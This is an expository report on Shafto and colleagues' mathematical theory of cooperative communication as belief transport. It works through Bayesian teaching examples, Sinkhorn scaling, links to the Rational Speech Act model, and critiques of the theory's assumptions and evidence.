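# Patrick Shafto's theory of cooperative communication as belief transport

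## What the theory describes and where it came from

In cooperative communication, one person chooses what to show or say to help another reach a particular conclusion, and the other person knows that this is the aim. Parents do this when they name objects for children, as do schoolteachers and people in ordinary conversation. Patrick Shafto, Pei Wang, Junqi Wang and colleagues at Rutgers University have built a mathematical theory of it. The theory combines Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, with optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

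Suppose a teacher can explain a word of an unfamiliar language only by holding up one picture of something the word applies to. The word means either "dog" or "animal", and the teacher has a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat. The teacher holds up the dog. That picture fits both meanings, so a learner who considers only the fit has an even chance of choosing correctly. The learner can do better by asking why the teacher chose that picture. If the word meant "animal", a helpful teacher would have held up the cat, because that would have ruled out "dog". So the word probably means "dog". A teacher who expects the learner to reason this way can use the dog picture with some confidence.

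### The parts of the model

The teacher is the agent who chooses data to convey a hypothesis, and the learner is the agent who infers the hypothesis from the data. They could equally be a speaker and a listener, or a human and a robot. Here the hypotheses are the two meanings and the data are the two pictures. A table called the consistency matrix, or M, has a row for each datum and a column for each hypothesis, and its entries show how well they fit:

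| | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| dog picture | 1 | 1 |
| cat picture | 0 | 1 |

Entries can also lie between 0 and 1, because the learner may not know which of several situations applies or because the measurements may be noisy (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017, *Optimal Cooperative Inference*).

The model also needs two priors, which are probabilities set before any communication. The learner's prior covers the hypotheses. The teacher's prior covers the data, and gives how likely the teacher is to use each picture before considering which meaning to convey. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call M and the two priors together the common ground. They first assume that both agents know all of it, which is a strong assumption to make about any two people.

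Ordinary Bayesian learning can already take into account why the learner was shown a particular picture. By Bayes' theorem, the learner's belief in a hypothesis after seeing a datum is proportional to the prior for that hypothesis times the probability of getting that datum if the hypothesis is true. The second factor depends on how the data are chosen. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) contrasts teaching with two kinds of random sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks an object at random and then says whether the word applies to it. With equal priors, a dog picked this way leaves the learner's belief in "dog" at 1/2. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random among the objects the word applies to. The dog picture then has probability 1 if the word means "dog" and 1/2 if it means "animal", so the learner's belief in "dog" rises to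 2/3. A teacher instead picks the example that will help, which depends on what the learner will infer from it.

There is some evidence that even infants respond to the difference. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under container A, then hid it under container B while a ten-month-old watched. Infants often kept searching under A, but they did so much less when the adult left out teaching signals, such as calling the child's name and looking back and forth between child and container. This suggests that people treat evidence from a teacher as special from very early on, though it falls far short of showing that infants compute anything like what the theory describes.

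### Two equations that depend on each other

Yang and colleagues define cooperative inference as a pair of equations, one for each agent:

$$P_L(h \mid d) = \frac{P_T(d \mid h)\, P_{L_0}(h)}{P_L(d)}$$

$$P_T(d \mid h) = \frac{P_L(h \mid d)\, P_{T_0}(d)}{P_T(h)}$$

In the first equation, the probability the learner gives to hypothesis *h* after seeing datum *d* equals the probability that the teacher would choose *d* to convey *h*, times the learner's prior for *h*, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the second, the probability that the teacher chooses *d* to convey *h* equals the probability that the learner would infer *h* from *d*, times the teacher's prior for *d*, again divided by a constant.

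Neither equation can be solved alone, because each takes the other's answer as its input. The coin-toss learner, for example, splits belief evenly on seeing the dog. If both priors are equal, a teacher who wants to convey "animal" to this learner should show the cat with probability 2/3 and the dog with probability 1/3, because the learner believes "animal" twice as strongly after seeing the cat. To convey "dog", the teacher should always show the dog. But a learner who knows that the teacher behaves this way should, on seeing the dog, give "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4. The teacher's probabilities were calculated for a learner who splits belief evenly, so they now have to change too.

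A solution is a pair of strategies that neither the teacher nor the learner has further reason to revise. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) works through a table with these same entries. In its solution, the teacher always uses the first datum for the first hypothesis and the second datum for the second, and the learner always reads them that way. Repeating the corrections above, a procedure mathematicians call Sinkhorn scaling, leads to this pair.

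The two equations require only that the agents be right about each other. M appears in neither equation, so with equal priors, a pair who use the cat picture for "dog" and the dog picture for "animal" would satisfy both, as would a pair who choose and guess at random. The pictures' meanings have to come from M, which is the starting point for the corrections, and a zero in M stays zero throughout. Yang and colleagues therefore describe cooperative inference as a way of turning one shared convention into a more effective one, without the two agents having to agree on a code beforehand.

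### Measuring whether the message got through

The cooperative index is the average probability, from 0 to 1, that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher meant:

$$CI = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{h} \sum_{d} P_L(h \mid d)\, P_T(d \mid h)$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the inner sum gives the probability that the learner identifies it, taken over all the data the teacher might choose. The outer sum and the division average these probabilities, counting every hypothesis equally, however rare it is.

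Yang and colleagues apply the same formula to any teacher and any learner and call the result the Transmission Index. They call it the Cooperative Index when the two strategies are the end point of mutual reasoning. In their example of the general version, a teacher always uses the first of two data for the first hypothesis and the second for the second. The index is 1 if the learner reads the data in the same way, 0 if the learner has the two meanings swapped, and 1/2 if the learner finds both hypotheses equally likely whatever the teacher shows.

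The swapped learner therefore does worse than one who ignores the teacher. Interpreting a score also requires knowing how many hypotheses there are, since 1/2 is no better than blind guessing among two hypotheses but much better than blind guessing among a hundred.

In the picture example, a teacher could pick at random among the pictures that fit, and a learner could split belief among the meanings that fit. That pair scores 5/8, while the cooperative pair scores 1 with the same pictures and the same M.

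Cooperation does not always raise the index to 1. For tables with as many data as hypotheses, and with equal priors, Yang and colleagues prove that the index reaches 1 exactly when there is only one way to pair each datum with a different hypothesis without using a zero entry. The picture table meets this condition because the cat picture can go only with "animal", which leaves the dog picture for "dog". If the zero were a 1, both pictures would fit both meanings equally well, and there would be two such pairings. The index would then stay at 1/2 however long the two agents reasoned about each other, because mutual reasoning can only sharpen differences that M already contains.

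### From a pile of earth to a table of probabilities

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth from one shape into another with the least effort. If the earth starts in several heaps and must fill several holes, a plan is a table with a row for each heap and a column for each hole. Each entry is the amount of earth to move from that heap to that hole. Each row must add up to the amount in its heap, and each column to the amount required to fill its hole. A second table gives the cost of moving one unit of earth along each route. The plan's total cost is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. Optimal transport is the search for the plan with the lowest total cost that has the required row and column totals.

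Nothing in this depends on earth. The amounts can be probabilities, in which case the totals are two probability distributions and the plan is a joint distribution that links them. Wang and colleagues put data in the rows and hypotheses in the columns. The row totals are the prior over data and the column totals are the prior over hypotheses. A table of this kind is a communication plan, and it tells how often each datum goes with each hypothesis. With equal priors, every possible plan for the picture example has the same form:

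| | "dog" | "animal" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog picture | *a* | 1/2 − *a* | 1/2 |
| cat picture | 1/2 − *a* | *a* | 1/2 |
| total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The totals leave one number free, *a*. At *a* = 1/4 the pictures carry no information about the meanings, and at *a* = 1/2 each picture goes with one meaning only. The value of *a* depends on the costs. For the teacher, pairing a datum with a hypothesis has a low cost if the learner is likely to infer that hypothesis from the datum and the datum takes little effort to use. No learner who knows M would infer "dog" from the cat picture, so that cell has infinite cost and must stay empty. *a* must therefore be 1/2, the same answer the two equations gave. In larger tables, many plans with finite cost usually remain. The theory then adds a bonus for spreading probability out, and a greediness parameter λ sets how much the bonus counts.

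In Wang and colleagues' formal statement of the theory, the teacher minimises the cost of transforming the shared prior over *hypotheses* into the shared prior over *data*. The plan couples these two distributions, and the learner's prior is one of its fixed totals, so it stays the same throughout. The name "belief transport" can wrongly suggest that the plan carries the learner's old belief to a new one. Wang and colleagues encourage this reading when they describe teaching as selecting data that move the learner's beliefs from an initial state to a desired one.

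The learner's beliefs change in a separate step, when a picture arrives and the learner reads a single row. Dividing the dog row by its total raises the learner's probability of "dog" from 1/2 to 1, and dividing the cat row by its total lowers it from 1/2 to 0. Averaged over the two pictures, the probability of "dog" is still 1/2. The plan is therefore more like a shared codebook than a description of how the learner gains knowledge.

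The fixed totals also require the teacher, over many occasions, to use each datum exactly as often as the prior over data dictates, which a helpful teacher would not obviously need to do. Suppose the word means "dog" nine times in ten and "animal" otherwise, while the two pictures keep their equal totals. The cat row must then sum to 1/2, but the cat picture fits only "animal", and that column sums to only 1/10, so no plan exists. A sensible teacher would show the dog more often, but in this example, at least, the prior over data is a strict quota rather than a preference.

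### The line of papers

Shafto is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers. He joined DARPA, the research arm of the US Defense Department, as a programme manager in September 2023 (DARPA, *Patrick Shafto*), and his slides for a February 2026 talk still list both posts (Shafto 2026, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*). The work began with a 2008 conference paper by Shafto and Noah Goodman on teaching games, experiments in which people choose examples to convey something such as a rectangle, or infer it from examples that a teacher chose. In 2014 Shafto and colleagues expanded this into a full account of pedagogical reasoning, with three experiments on different kinds of concept. *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, published in 2018, moved from fitting behaviour to analysing when cooperation should help. In 2019 Wang and colleagues generalised this work by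 proving that the mutual corrections also settle down for tables with unequal numbers of data and hypotheses. They also drew the first connection to optimal transport, but remarked that scaling a table to arbitrary row and column totals had "no statistical basis for our setting". The transport theory, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, gave those totals a meaning by identifying them with the priors, and treated many earlier models of teaching, language and robotics as special cases. An article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* introduced the idea to psychologists in 2021, and Shafto presented it to a mathematics workshop on collective intelligence in February 2022 (Shafto 2022, *Cooperative communication as Belief Transport*).

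## Computing a plan for teaching and learning

In the picture example, the empty cell left only one possible plan. Most tables leave many, so the theory needs a rule for choosing among them. The transport theory that Wang and colleagues presented in 2020 supplies one, and applying it takes six steps:

1. Write down M.
2. Set the two priors, which fix the plan's row and column totals.
3. Work out what each pairing of a datum with a hypothesis costs the teacher and what it costs the learner.
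4. Choose the greediness parameter λ.
5. Turn the costs into a starting table, and rescale its rows and columns until both sets of totals are right.
6. Divide each column of the result by its total to get the teacher's probabilities, and each row by its total to get the learner's.

### Costs and greediness

The teacher's cost of pairing datum *d* with hypothesis *h* is

$$C^T(d,h) = -\log P_L(h \mid d) + S_T(d)$$

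The first term is zero if the learner is certain to infer *h* from *d*, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The second term is the expense of using *d*. The learner's cost is the mirror image, with a term $S_L(h)$ that depends on the learner's prior for *h*:

$$C^L(d,h) = -\log P_T(d \mid h) + S_L(h)$$

Each cost contains the other agent's probabilities, so the calculation has to start from a guess at them. The teacher can begin by assuming that the learner uses only M and gets probabilities by dividing each row of M by its total. With no expenses, the cost of the dog picture is then log 2 for either meaning. The cost of the cat picture is 0 for "animal" and infinite for "dog".

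The best plan minimises the total cost minus a bonus for spreading probability out:

$$P^{(\lambda)} = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ \langle C, P \rangle - \frac{1}{\lambda} H(P) \right\}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{d,h} P(d,h) \log P(d,h)$$

The choice is limited to plans with the required totals. ⟨C, P⟩ is the plan's total cost, and H is its entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly. The 2020 paper omits the minus sign from H, which would penalize spreading probability evenly instead of rewarding it.

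Since λ divides the bonus, it sets how strongly the plan favours the lowest-cost pairings. As λ approaches zero, the bonus dominates, and if M has no zeros, the information the data carry about the hypotheses falls to zero. As λ grows, the plan becomes nearly deterministic. For square tables with equal priors, it concentrates on the one-to-one pairing of data with hypotheses whose entries in M have the largest product, or on several pairings if they tie. A large λ also magnifies any differences between the two agents' tables.

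Wang and colleagues point out that, because the totals are fixed, rewarding a teacher for being less predictable amounts to penalizing the information that the data carry about the hypotheses. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they compress a file and accept some distortion. This penalty is an assumption about the agents and doesn't follow from their wish to be understood.

### Sinkhorn scaling

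Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best plan is always the table with entries $e^{-\lambda C(d,h)}$, with each row and each column multiplied by its own number. Sinkhorn scaling finds these multipliers by rescaling every row to its required total, then every column. Rescaling the columns usually changes the row totals, so the two steps are repeated until nothing changes.

Wang and colleagues give a small example in which the two rows must add up to 3/8 and 5/8, and so must the two columns. The starting table has 1 and 1/2 in its first row and 1/4 and 1 in its second. Rescaling the rows gives 1/4 and 1/8 in the first and 1/8 and 1/2 in the second. The columns now also add up to 3/8 and 5/8, so the calculation ends after half a round, though most tables take longer.

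With λ = 1 and no expenses, the starting table is M with its rows normalised, and the result solves the two Bayesian equations of cooperative inference. For any other λ, each entry is first raised to the power λ. The learner's costs lead to the same joint plan as the teacher's, because the two starting tables differ only by row and column multipliers.

For the same reason, the expense term $S_T(d)$ has no effect on the full solution. It adds the same amount to every cell in a row, which multiplies that row of the starting table by a constant, and the next rescaling removes the constant. A teacher who finds cats hard to draw therefore uses the cat picture as often as if cats were easy to draw. Effort can affect the full solution only if the modeller builds it into the prior over data. Models that stop rescaling after a round or two keep some of the term's effect.

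### The picture table by hand

With equal priors and a square table, it is simpler to scale every row and column to 1 and divide by the number of rows at the end. Yang and colleagues give the tables for every round of its scaling, from which the index follows:

| Round | Learner's probability of "dog" after the dog picture | Teacher's probability of the dog picture for "animal" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
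| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| *k* | 1 − 1/(2*k*) | 1/(2*k* + 1) | 2*k*/(2*k* + 1) |

The limit is the identity table, which has 1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere, and an index of 1. The tables approach this limit slowly, because the learner's remaining belief in "animal" after the dog picture shrinks only as 1/(2*k*). The index therefore takes 50 rounds to reach 0.99 and 500 to reach 0.999.

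The delay comes from the 1 that links the dog picture to "animal". This entry can't be part of a complete one-to-one pairing, because using it would leave only "dog" for the cat picture. Wang and colleagues showed in 2019 that deleting all such entries first leaves the limit unchanged and makes convergence linear, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. In this example, deleting the entry immediately produces the identity table.

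### Which tables allow perfect communication

A positive diagonal is a one-to-one pairing of rows and columns that avoids every zero. With equal priors, a square table has an index of 1 exactly when it has a single positive diagonal. Yang and colleagues prove that these are the tables that are triangular up to reordering, meaning that their rows and columns can be arranged with only zeros below the main diagonal and none on it. Under scaling, entries on a positive diagonal stay positive and all others shrink to zero. If there is only one positive diagonal, only its entries remain, so each datum is paired with its own hypothesis. If there are two or more, parts of each remain and leave some ambiguity.

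In a triangular table, some datum fits only one hypothesis. Once that pair is removed, another datum fits only one of the remaining hypotheses, and so on until every hypothesis is paired with a datum. Suppose a word could mean "dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", and the teacher has pictures of a dalmatian, a poodle and a cat. The cat fits only "animal". With the cat and "animal" removed, the poodle fits only "dog", which leaves the picture of the dalmatian for "dalmatian".

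The theorem depends only on which entries are zero, not on the size of the others. If the dog picture were a terrible likeness, with a fit of 0.001 to "dog" and 1 to "animal", the limit would still be the identity table. This is hard to believe of real people, who would surely hesitate to read such a picture as "dog".

### How much depends on exact zeros

Now suppose that the cat picture fits "dog" very slightly, with an entry of 0.01 instead of 0. A quantity that scaling leaves unchanged gives the new limit without any iteration. In a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, multiplying a row or column by a number multiplies *ad* and *bc* equally, so the cross-ratio *ad*/*bc* stays the same. With equal priors, the limit has some number *x* on the diagonal and 1 − *x* off it, which gives

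$$\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^2 = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

The cross-ratio here is 100, so *x*/(1 − *x*) is 10 and *x* is 10/11. The index is (10/11)² + (1/11)², or about 0.83, so an entry of 0.01 lowers the pair's success by about a sixth. With an entry of 0.0001, the index is still only 0.98, because for small entries the loss is proportional to the square root of the entry.

This matters for anyone who builds M from a statistical model, since many standard models never assign a probability of exactly zero. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a straight line and a parabola. One data set has points at two positions, and both curves can pass through the middle of them. The other adds points at a third position, which makes the data rise in the middle, so a line fits badly. The two data sets correspond to the dog picture and the cat picture. When the assumed errors had a strict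 upper limit, the bad fit could count as impossible, and an index of 1 was attainable however large or small the rise was. With normally distributed errors or a distribution with fatter tails, an index of 1 was not attainable, because perfect communication in this theory requires the agents to rule some things out completely.

### Other tables, same limits

For larger square tables, Wang and colleagues define a cross-ratio as the product of the entries along one positive diagonal divided by the product along another. They prove that two tables have the same limit exactly when they have the same positive diagonals and the same cross-ratios. Such tables also have the same index.

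So the agents don't need to agree on how well a datum fits in absolute terms. If one of them thinks the dog picture suits every meaning twice as well as the other does, the plan stays the same. The plan also doesn't depend on how sophisticated a learner the teacher imagines at the start. In the 2020 theory, a teacher who expects the learner to use only M and a teacher who expects some reasoning about teachers arrive at the same plan, because the two imagined learners have the same cross-ratios.

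The convergence proof in the 2019 paper covers every discrete table without an empty row or column. If the table isn't square, the process converges to a pair of tables, one for each agent. For instance, if a picture of a horse is added to the original two, the teacher in the limit uses the cat and the horse equally often for "animal". The learner reads either one as "animal" with certainty, and the index is 1.

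In the transport theory, no plan exists for this table, even with equal priors, because the totals are fixed. The cat and horse rows together would have to put 2/3 of the probability in the "animal" column, whose total is only 1/2. The older procedure avoids this problem because it requires only that each agent's probabilities add up to 1, and lets the teacher use some pictures more often than others.

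### The plan as the smallest change to M

There is also a statistical way to describe the result. Relative entropy measures how far one table of probabilities departs from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_{d,h} P(d,h) \log \frac{P(d,h)}{M(d,h)}$$

At λ = 1, the plan is the table closest to M in relative entropy among all those with the required totals. For other values of λ, the starting table is M with each entry raised to the power λ, and the plan is the table closest to that. This is because multiplying the objective by λ gives the relative entropy between the plan and the starting table. Peyré's textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) covers both this reformulation and the speed of Sinkhorn scaling.

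On this reading, cooperation keeps as much of the shared table as the totals allow. Wang and colleagues also connect the plan to maximum-likelihood estimation and call it statistically optimal. It is optimal for an objective that includes the entropy bonus, but another plan can communicate better. In the example with 0.01, the plan for λ = 1 has an index of 0.83, while the identity pairing meets the same totals and has an index of 1. The plan's index depends on how much the bonus counts, and raising λ to 2 increases it to 0.98.

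### Teaching over several rounds

Teachers usually give more than one example. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the teacher shows one datum, and both the teacher and the learner redo the scaling.

With *n* possible data, they scale M until each row adds up to 1 and the column for each hypothesis adds up to *n* times the learner's current belief in it. The teacher divides the column for the true hypothesis by its total and draws a datum with the resulting probabilities. The row for that datum becomes the learner's new belief, which sets the column totals for the next round. The teacher knows the learner's starting belief, so it can track each change by doing the same calculations. The method requires at least as many data as hypotheses, no two columns that are multiples of each other, and no zeros in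 M. Having no zeros ensures that scaling always succeeds, but it excludes the original picture table.

One of the paper's examples uses a matrix with rows (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3). The first hypothesis is true and the learner starts undecided. If the first datum appears twice, the cooperative learner's belief in the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.634 and then 0.758. An ordinary Bayesian learner, who uses the same likelihoods in every round, reaches 0.6 and then 0.692.

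This comparison overstates the cooperative pair's advantage. In the first round, the cooperative teacher shows the first datum with probability 0.634, and the ordinary teacher with probability 0.75. Averaged over everything the two teachers might show, the learners' beliefs after two rounds are almost the same, at 0.566 with the cooperative teacher and 0.563 with the ordinary one.

The order of the data now matters too. In this example, the cooperative learner ends at 0.510 after seeing the first datum and then the second, and at 0.490 after seeing them in reverse. An ordinary learner would end at 0.429 either way. The usual proof that Bayesian learners find the truth relies on order making no difference, so Wang and colleagues needed a new one. They treat the learner's belief as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. They prove that if the learner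 initially gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability, the belief converges in probability to certainty in that hypothesis.

They also derive the long-run speed of learning and compare it with that of ordinary Bayesian learning on randomly generated tables. The cooperative pair learned faster on average and in more than half of the tables at every size tried. For square tables with more than 17 rows, the pair learned faster in all 100 million tables sampled at each size.

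The main promise of teaching is that learners can learn from a few examples, and long-run speed is weak evidence of that. The paper therefore also simulates 20×20 tables, 300 of them for 5 rounds and 500 for 30 rounds. In both sets, cooperative learners had a higher average belief in the truth, and their results varied less. This is decent evidence that the method is efficient, at least for tables of this kind. But the ordinary teacher draws data at random from the true hypothesis without trying to help, so the simulations do not show how the method would compare with a simpler kind of helpful teaching.

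A grid-world example in the same paper suggests that the question is worth asking. A teacher stands midway between two possible goals in the upper corners of a grid and moves left, up or right to reveal that the left one is correct. Moving left or up shortens the route to that goal, but moving up also shortens the route to the other goal. The ordinary teacher chooses left and up equally often, while the cooperative teacher prefers left. However, if the goal's value falls by a tenth with each step of distance, the cooperative teacher's first move is to the *right* with probability 0.30, against 0.29 for the ordinary teacher. The difference is small, but cooperation should make this move less likely. It arises because the scaling gives every move an equal share of the total, even unhelpful ones.

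### When the teacher misjudges the learner

All of this assumes that the teacher can track the learner's belief exactly. Wang and colleagues simulated 3×3 and 4×4 tables to test what happens when the teacher is wrong about the learner's starting belief. The learner's average belief in the truth after unlimited teaching fell roughly linearly as the teacher's error grew.

A learner whose starting belief differs from what the teacher expected may never fully recover, whereas an ordinary Bayesian learner would, given enough data. The paper's results help explain why. Once the teacher thinks the learner is nearly certain of the truth, the column for the true hypothesis holds almost all the probability, so the teacher chooses almost evenly among the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner who receives evenly chosen data still becomes certain of some hypothesis, and that the chance of settling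 on any given hypothesis equals the learner's current average belief in it. A learner who was less convinced than the teacher supposed can therefore become certain of the wrong hypothesis.

The simulations also changed one column of the learner's table at a time. Success varied smoothly with these changes, but fell much faster in some directions than in others. In the grid world, the two agents disagreed slightly about how quickly the goal loses value with distance. The paper describes the cooperative method in this case as "relatively less stable" than ordinary Bayesian inference.

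Based on the simulations with different starting beliefs, Wang and colleagues conjecture a lower bound on long-run success. If the learner's starting belief and the teacher's estimate of it are less than ε apart, they expect success to exceed 1 − ε/θ, where θ is the probability that the teacher thinks the learner initially gives the truth. If the teacher thinks the learner starts with three equally likely hypotheses and the gap is 0.05, success would be at least 0.85. The bound is weakest when the teacher thinks the learner finds the truth improbable, which is also when teaching is most needed. The paper does not prove the bound, and the supporting simulations cover only eight tables.

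## Choosing how deeply to reason: earlier models as special cases

Sinkhorn scaling can stop early. For example, a teacher might work out what a learner who uses only M would infer, choose data accordingly and reason no further. Wang and colleagues argue that many existing models of teaching, language and human–robot interaction stop early in this way, and that they differ mainly in how many rounds they run and in λ. The models also differ in whether the agent chooses at random according to the calculated probabilities or always takes the best option. When Shafto, Junqi Wang and Pei Wang introduced the theory to psychologists in 2021, they listed this unification among its main benefits because it lets researchers analyse how the models differ.

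| Model | What it describes | Rounds | λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning | how people teach with examples and learn from them | to convergence | fitted to data | by probability |
| Cooperative inference | the pair of Bayesian equations | to convergence | 1 | by probability |
| Bayesian teaching | choosing examples for a Bayesian learner | 1 | 1 | by probability |
| Machine teaching | finding the best training data for a learning algorithm | 1 | none | single best |
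| Naive utility calculus | inferring people's costs and rewards from their actions | 1 | 1 | by probability |
| Rational Speech Act model (RSA) | choosing and interpreting words | 1–2 | fitted to data | by probability |
| Value alignment | a robot learning a person's goal from what the person does | 1 | fitted to data | single best |

Some of these earlier models are special cases only in a loose sense. Pedagogical reasoning and cooperative inference compute the transport plan itself, but the one-step models stop before the row and column totals are both correct, so their results are usually not transport plans. Wang and colleagues call the one-step models approximations to the full solution, but a psychologist may prefer one because people seem to reason that way.

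Value alignment fits the theory least closely. The person knows the goal and chooses an action that helps reveal it, which corresponds to one round of scaling. The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected value for the person. Wang and colleagues treat the robot as the teacher at this point, but deciding what to do is not quite the same as choosing a message.

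They also warn that choosing the single best option for each meaning can fail. Suppose one gesture makes a naive learner 45% sure of each of two meanings, and no other gesture does better for either. A teacher who chooses the best gesture for each meaning separately will use this one for both, and the learner can't tell which meaning is intended. Full scaling with a large λ avoids this if one pairing of gestures with meanings is better than all the others. In the picture example, though, choosing the best picture for each meaning works perfectly after a single step.

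### Deriving RSA

RSA starts with a literal listener, who uses only M:

$$L_0(h \mid d) = \frac{M(d,h)}{\sum_{h'} M(d,h')}$$

This is M with each row divided by its total. A speaker who wants to inform this listener gives each word the utility

$$U(d;h) = \log L_0(h \mid d) - S(d)$$

where *S*(*d*) is the effort of saying *d*. This is the teacher's cost from the transport theory with its sign reversed. The speaker then chooses words with probabilities

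$$P_T(d \mid h) \propto e^{\alpha U(d;h)} = e^{-\alpha C^T(d,h)}$$

where α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best word. If λ = α, the right-hand side is the starting table for Sinkhorn scaling. (The supplement to the 2020 paper has λ = −α, which must be a slip, since λ is positive.) Making the speaker's probabilities add up to one for each hypothesis means dividing each column by its total, which is one column rescaling. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons about this speaker:

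$$P_L(h \mid d) \propto P_T(d \mid h)\, P(h)$$

Multiplying each column by the prior for its hypothesis gives the column its required total. Dividing each row by its total then gives the listener's probabilities, which is the last step in the basic RSA model.

In the picture example with α = 1 and no effort, this speaker and listener match the first corrections worked out earlier. Their cooperative index is 3/4, compared with 1 for full scaling. Wang and colleagues cite nested meanings like these as a case where one-step models fall far short of full scaling.

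But a larger α can make up for much of the missing depth. In this example, the one-step index is (1 + 2^α)/(2 + 2^α). At α = 3.4, a value from a model of human data discussed below, the index is 0.92, about the same as after six rounds of scaling at λ = 1.

### Further rounds of RSA

With more rounds, RSA converges to the transport plan if α = 1, the priors are equal, words take no effort and there are as many words as meanings. For other values of α it doesn't, because the RSA speaker applies α again in every round, whereas the transport calculation applies λ once, at the start.

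When the cat picture fits "dog" with a value of 0.01, the cross-ratio is 100. Rescaling doesn't change it, but each new RSA speaker raises it to the power α. After ten speakers, it is about 5 if α is 0.9 and over two trillion if α is 1.2. In the transport plan, it is 63 for the first α and 251 for the second, however long the scaling runs. So the words of RSA agents with α below 1 gradually stop conveying information, while agents with α above 1 become almost deterministic.

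Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that α = 1 is the critical value for tables without zeros, with equal priors, no effort and as many words as meanings. They also refuted a conjecture that further rounds of RSA always improve communication, and in their simulation with α = 0.9 communication got worse. They remark that the transport approach covers only one iteration of RSA, except when α = 1. This seems right, and it limits the claim that the transport theory unifies earlier models. The theory includes RSA as researchers often use it, but not RSA's own account of deeper reasoning.

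### How often to use each word

Zaslavsky and colleagues also asked what the rounds of RSA optimise. In this report's notation, they showed that each round increases, or at least doesn't reduce,

$$H(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{H}) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[C]$$

The first term is the speaker's unpredictability once the meaning is known, and the second is α times the expected cost. They proposed an alternative from rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compressing messages when some error is acceptable. It minimises

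$$I(\mathcal{D};\mathcal{H}) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[C], \qquad I(\mathcal{D};\mathcal{H}) = H(\mathcal{D}) - H(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{H})$$

where *I* is the information that words carry about meanings. The two objectives differ only by $H(\mathcal{D})$, which measures how evenly the speaker uses the words overall. RSA rewards evenness for its own sake, and the rate–distortion version does not.

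The transport theory fixes how often each word occurs, so $H(\mathcal{D})$ is constant and the difference disappears. Wang and colleagues use this to rewrite their objective as expected cost plus *I*/λ. This is a rate–distortion problem with an extra constraint, because ordinary compression lets the frequencies of code words vary.

The constraint can force a speaker to use a word it doesn't need. Zaslavsky and colleagues simulated a speaker who could describe three characters as having a hat, glasses or a moustache, or say "friend", which fits all of them. With α at 0.5, which puts little weight on being understood, the RSA speaker used all four words almost equally often, while the rate–distortion speaker always said "friend". A transport speaker with equal totals would have to say "friend" exactly a quarter of the time at every λ, even though the other three words are enough to identify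 everyone.

The best reply is that the totals needn't be equal, since a modeller could set them from how often people use each word. But then the theory takes word frequencies as an input, and a model of word choice ought to explain those frequencies.

*Generalized Belief Transport* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2023) replaced the fixed totals with adjustable penalties for missing them. Enforcing only the totals for hypotheses gives an ordinary Bayesian learner, and enforcing both sets gives a cooperative one, with a continuous range of learners in between. The modeller now has to choose the strength of each penalty.

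### What the reviewers objected to

Wang and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the 2020 paper at NeurIPS, and one of its three reviewers called it "potentially the definitive paper" on the mathematics of cooperative communication. The same reviewer noted that two earlier papers, both from Shafto's group, had already connected the subject to optimal transport and Sinkhorn scaling. The reviewer still considered the 2020 paper an advance, and it does extend the result from equal priors to arbitrary ones.

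Another reviewer complained that Wang and colleagues ignored game theory when they claimed there was no strong mathematical framework for cooperative communication. Game theorists have long studied signalling games, in which a sender who knows something chooses a signal and a receiver acts on it. They look for equilibria, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. A solution to the two equations of cooperative inference resembles such an equilibrium.

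Such games often have many equilibria, including ones with the meanings swapped. The theory contributes a definite method, Sinkhorn scaling, for getting from a shared M to one particular solution, but the published paper doesn't make this comparison. A unifying scheme is also weak evidence by itself, since more than one scheme can accommodate the same models. *Communicative Learning*, a framework based on mutual reasoning between teacher and student, also treats many earlier models as special cases.

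The remaining reviewer was mainly concerned about the lack of experiments and wanted to see the theory applied to harder tasks with several interacting agents. The paper's simulations don't include such tasks. Its only comparison with measured human behaviour reuses data from Goodman and Stuhlmüller's *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013).

### Betting on apples

There are three apples on a table, each red or green. A speaker looks at them and says that none, some or all of them are red, and listeners bet on how many are red. "Some" is literally true when all three are red, but listeners who hear it tend to bet on one or two.

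Both models assume that each apple has the same chance of being red, called the base rate. For RSA, Wang and colleagues used a base rate of 0.62 and λ = 3.4. For full transport, they used a base rate of 0.82, and λ made no difference because each word either fits a number completely or not at all, so raising the entries to the power λ does not change the result after scaling.

Both models capture the inference from "some" to "not all", but their detailed predictions conflict. When one or two apples are red, "some" is the only true statement available, so in either model the listener's odds on two rather than one equal the prior odds. These are 1.6 to 1 with RSA's base rate and 4.6 to 1 with the transport model's. The bets could help decide between the models, but Wang and colleagues show the predictions and the average bets side by side without a measure of fit.

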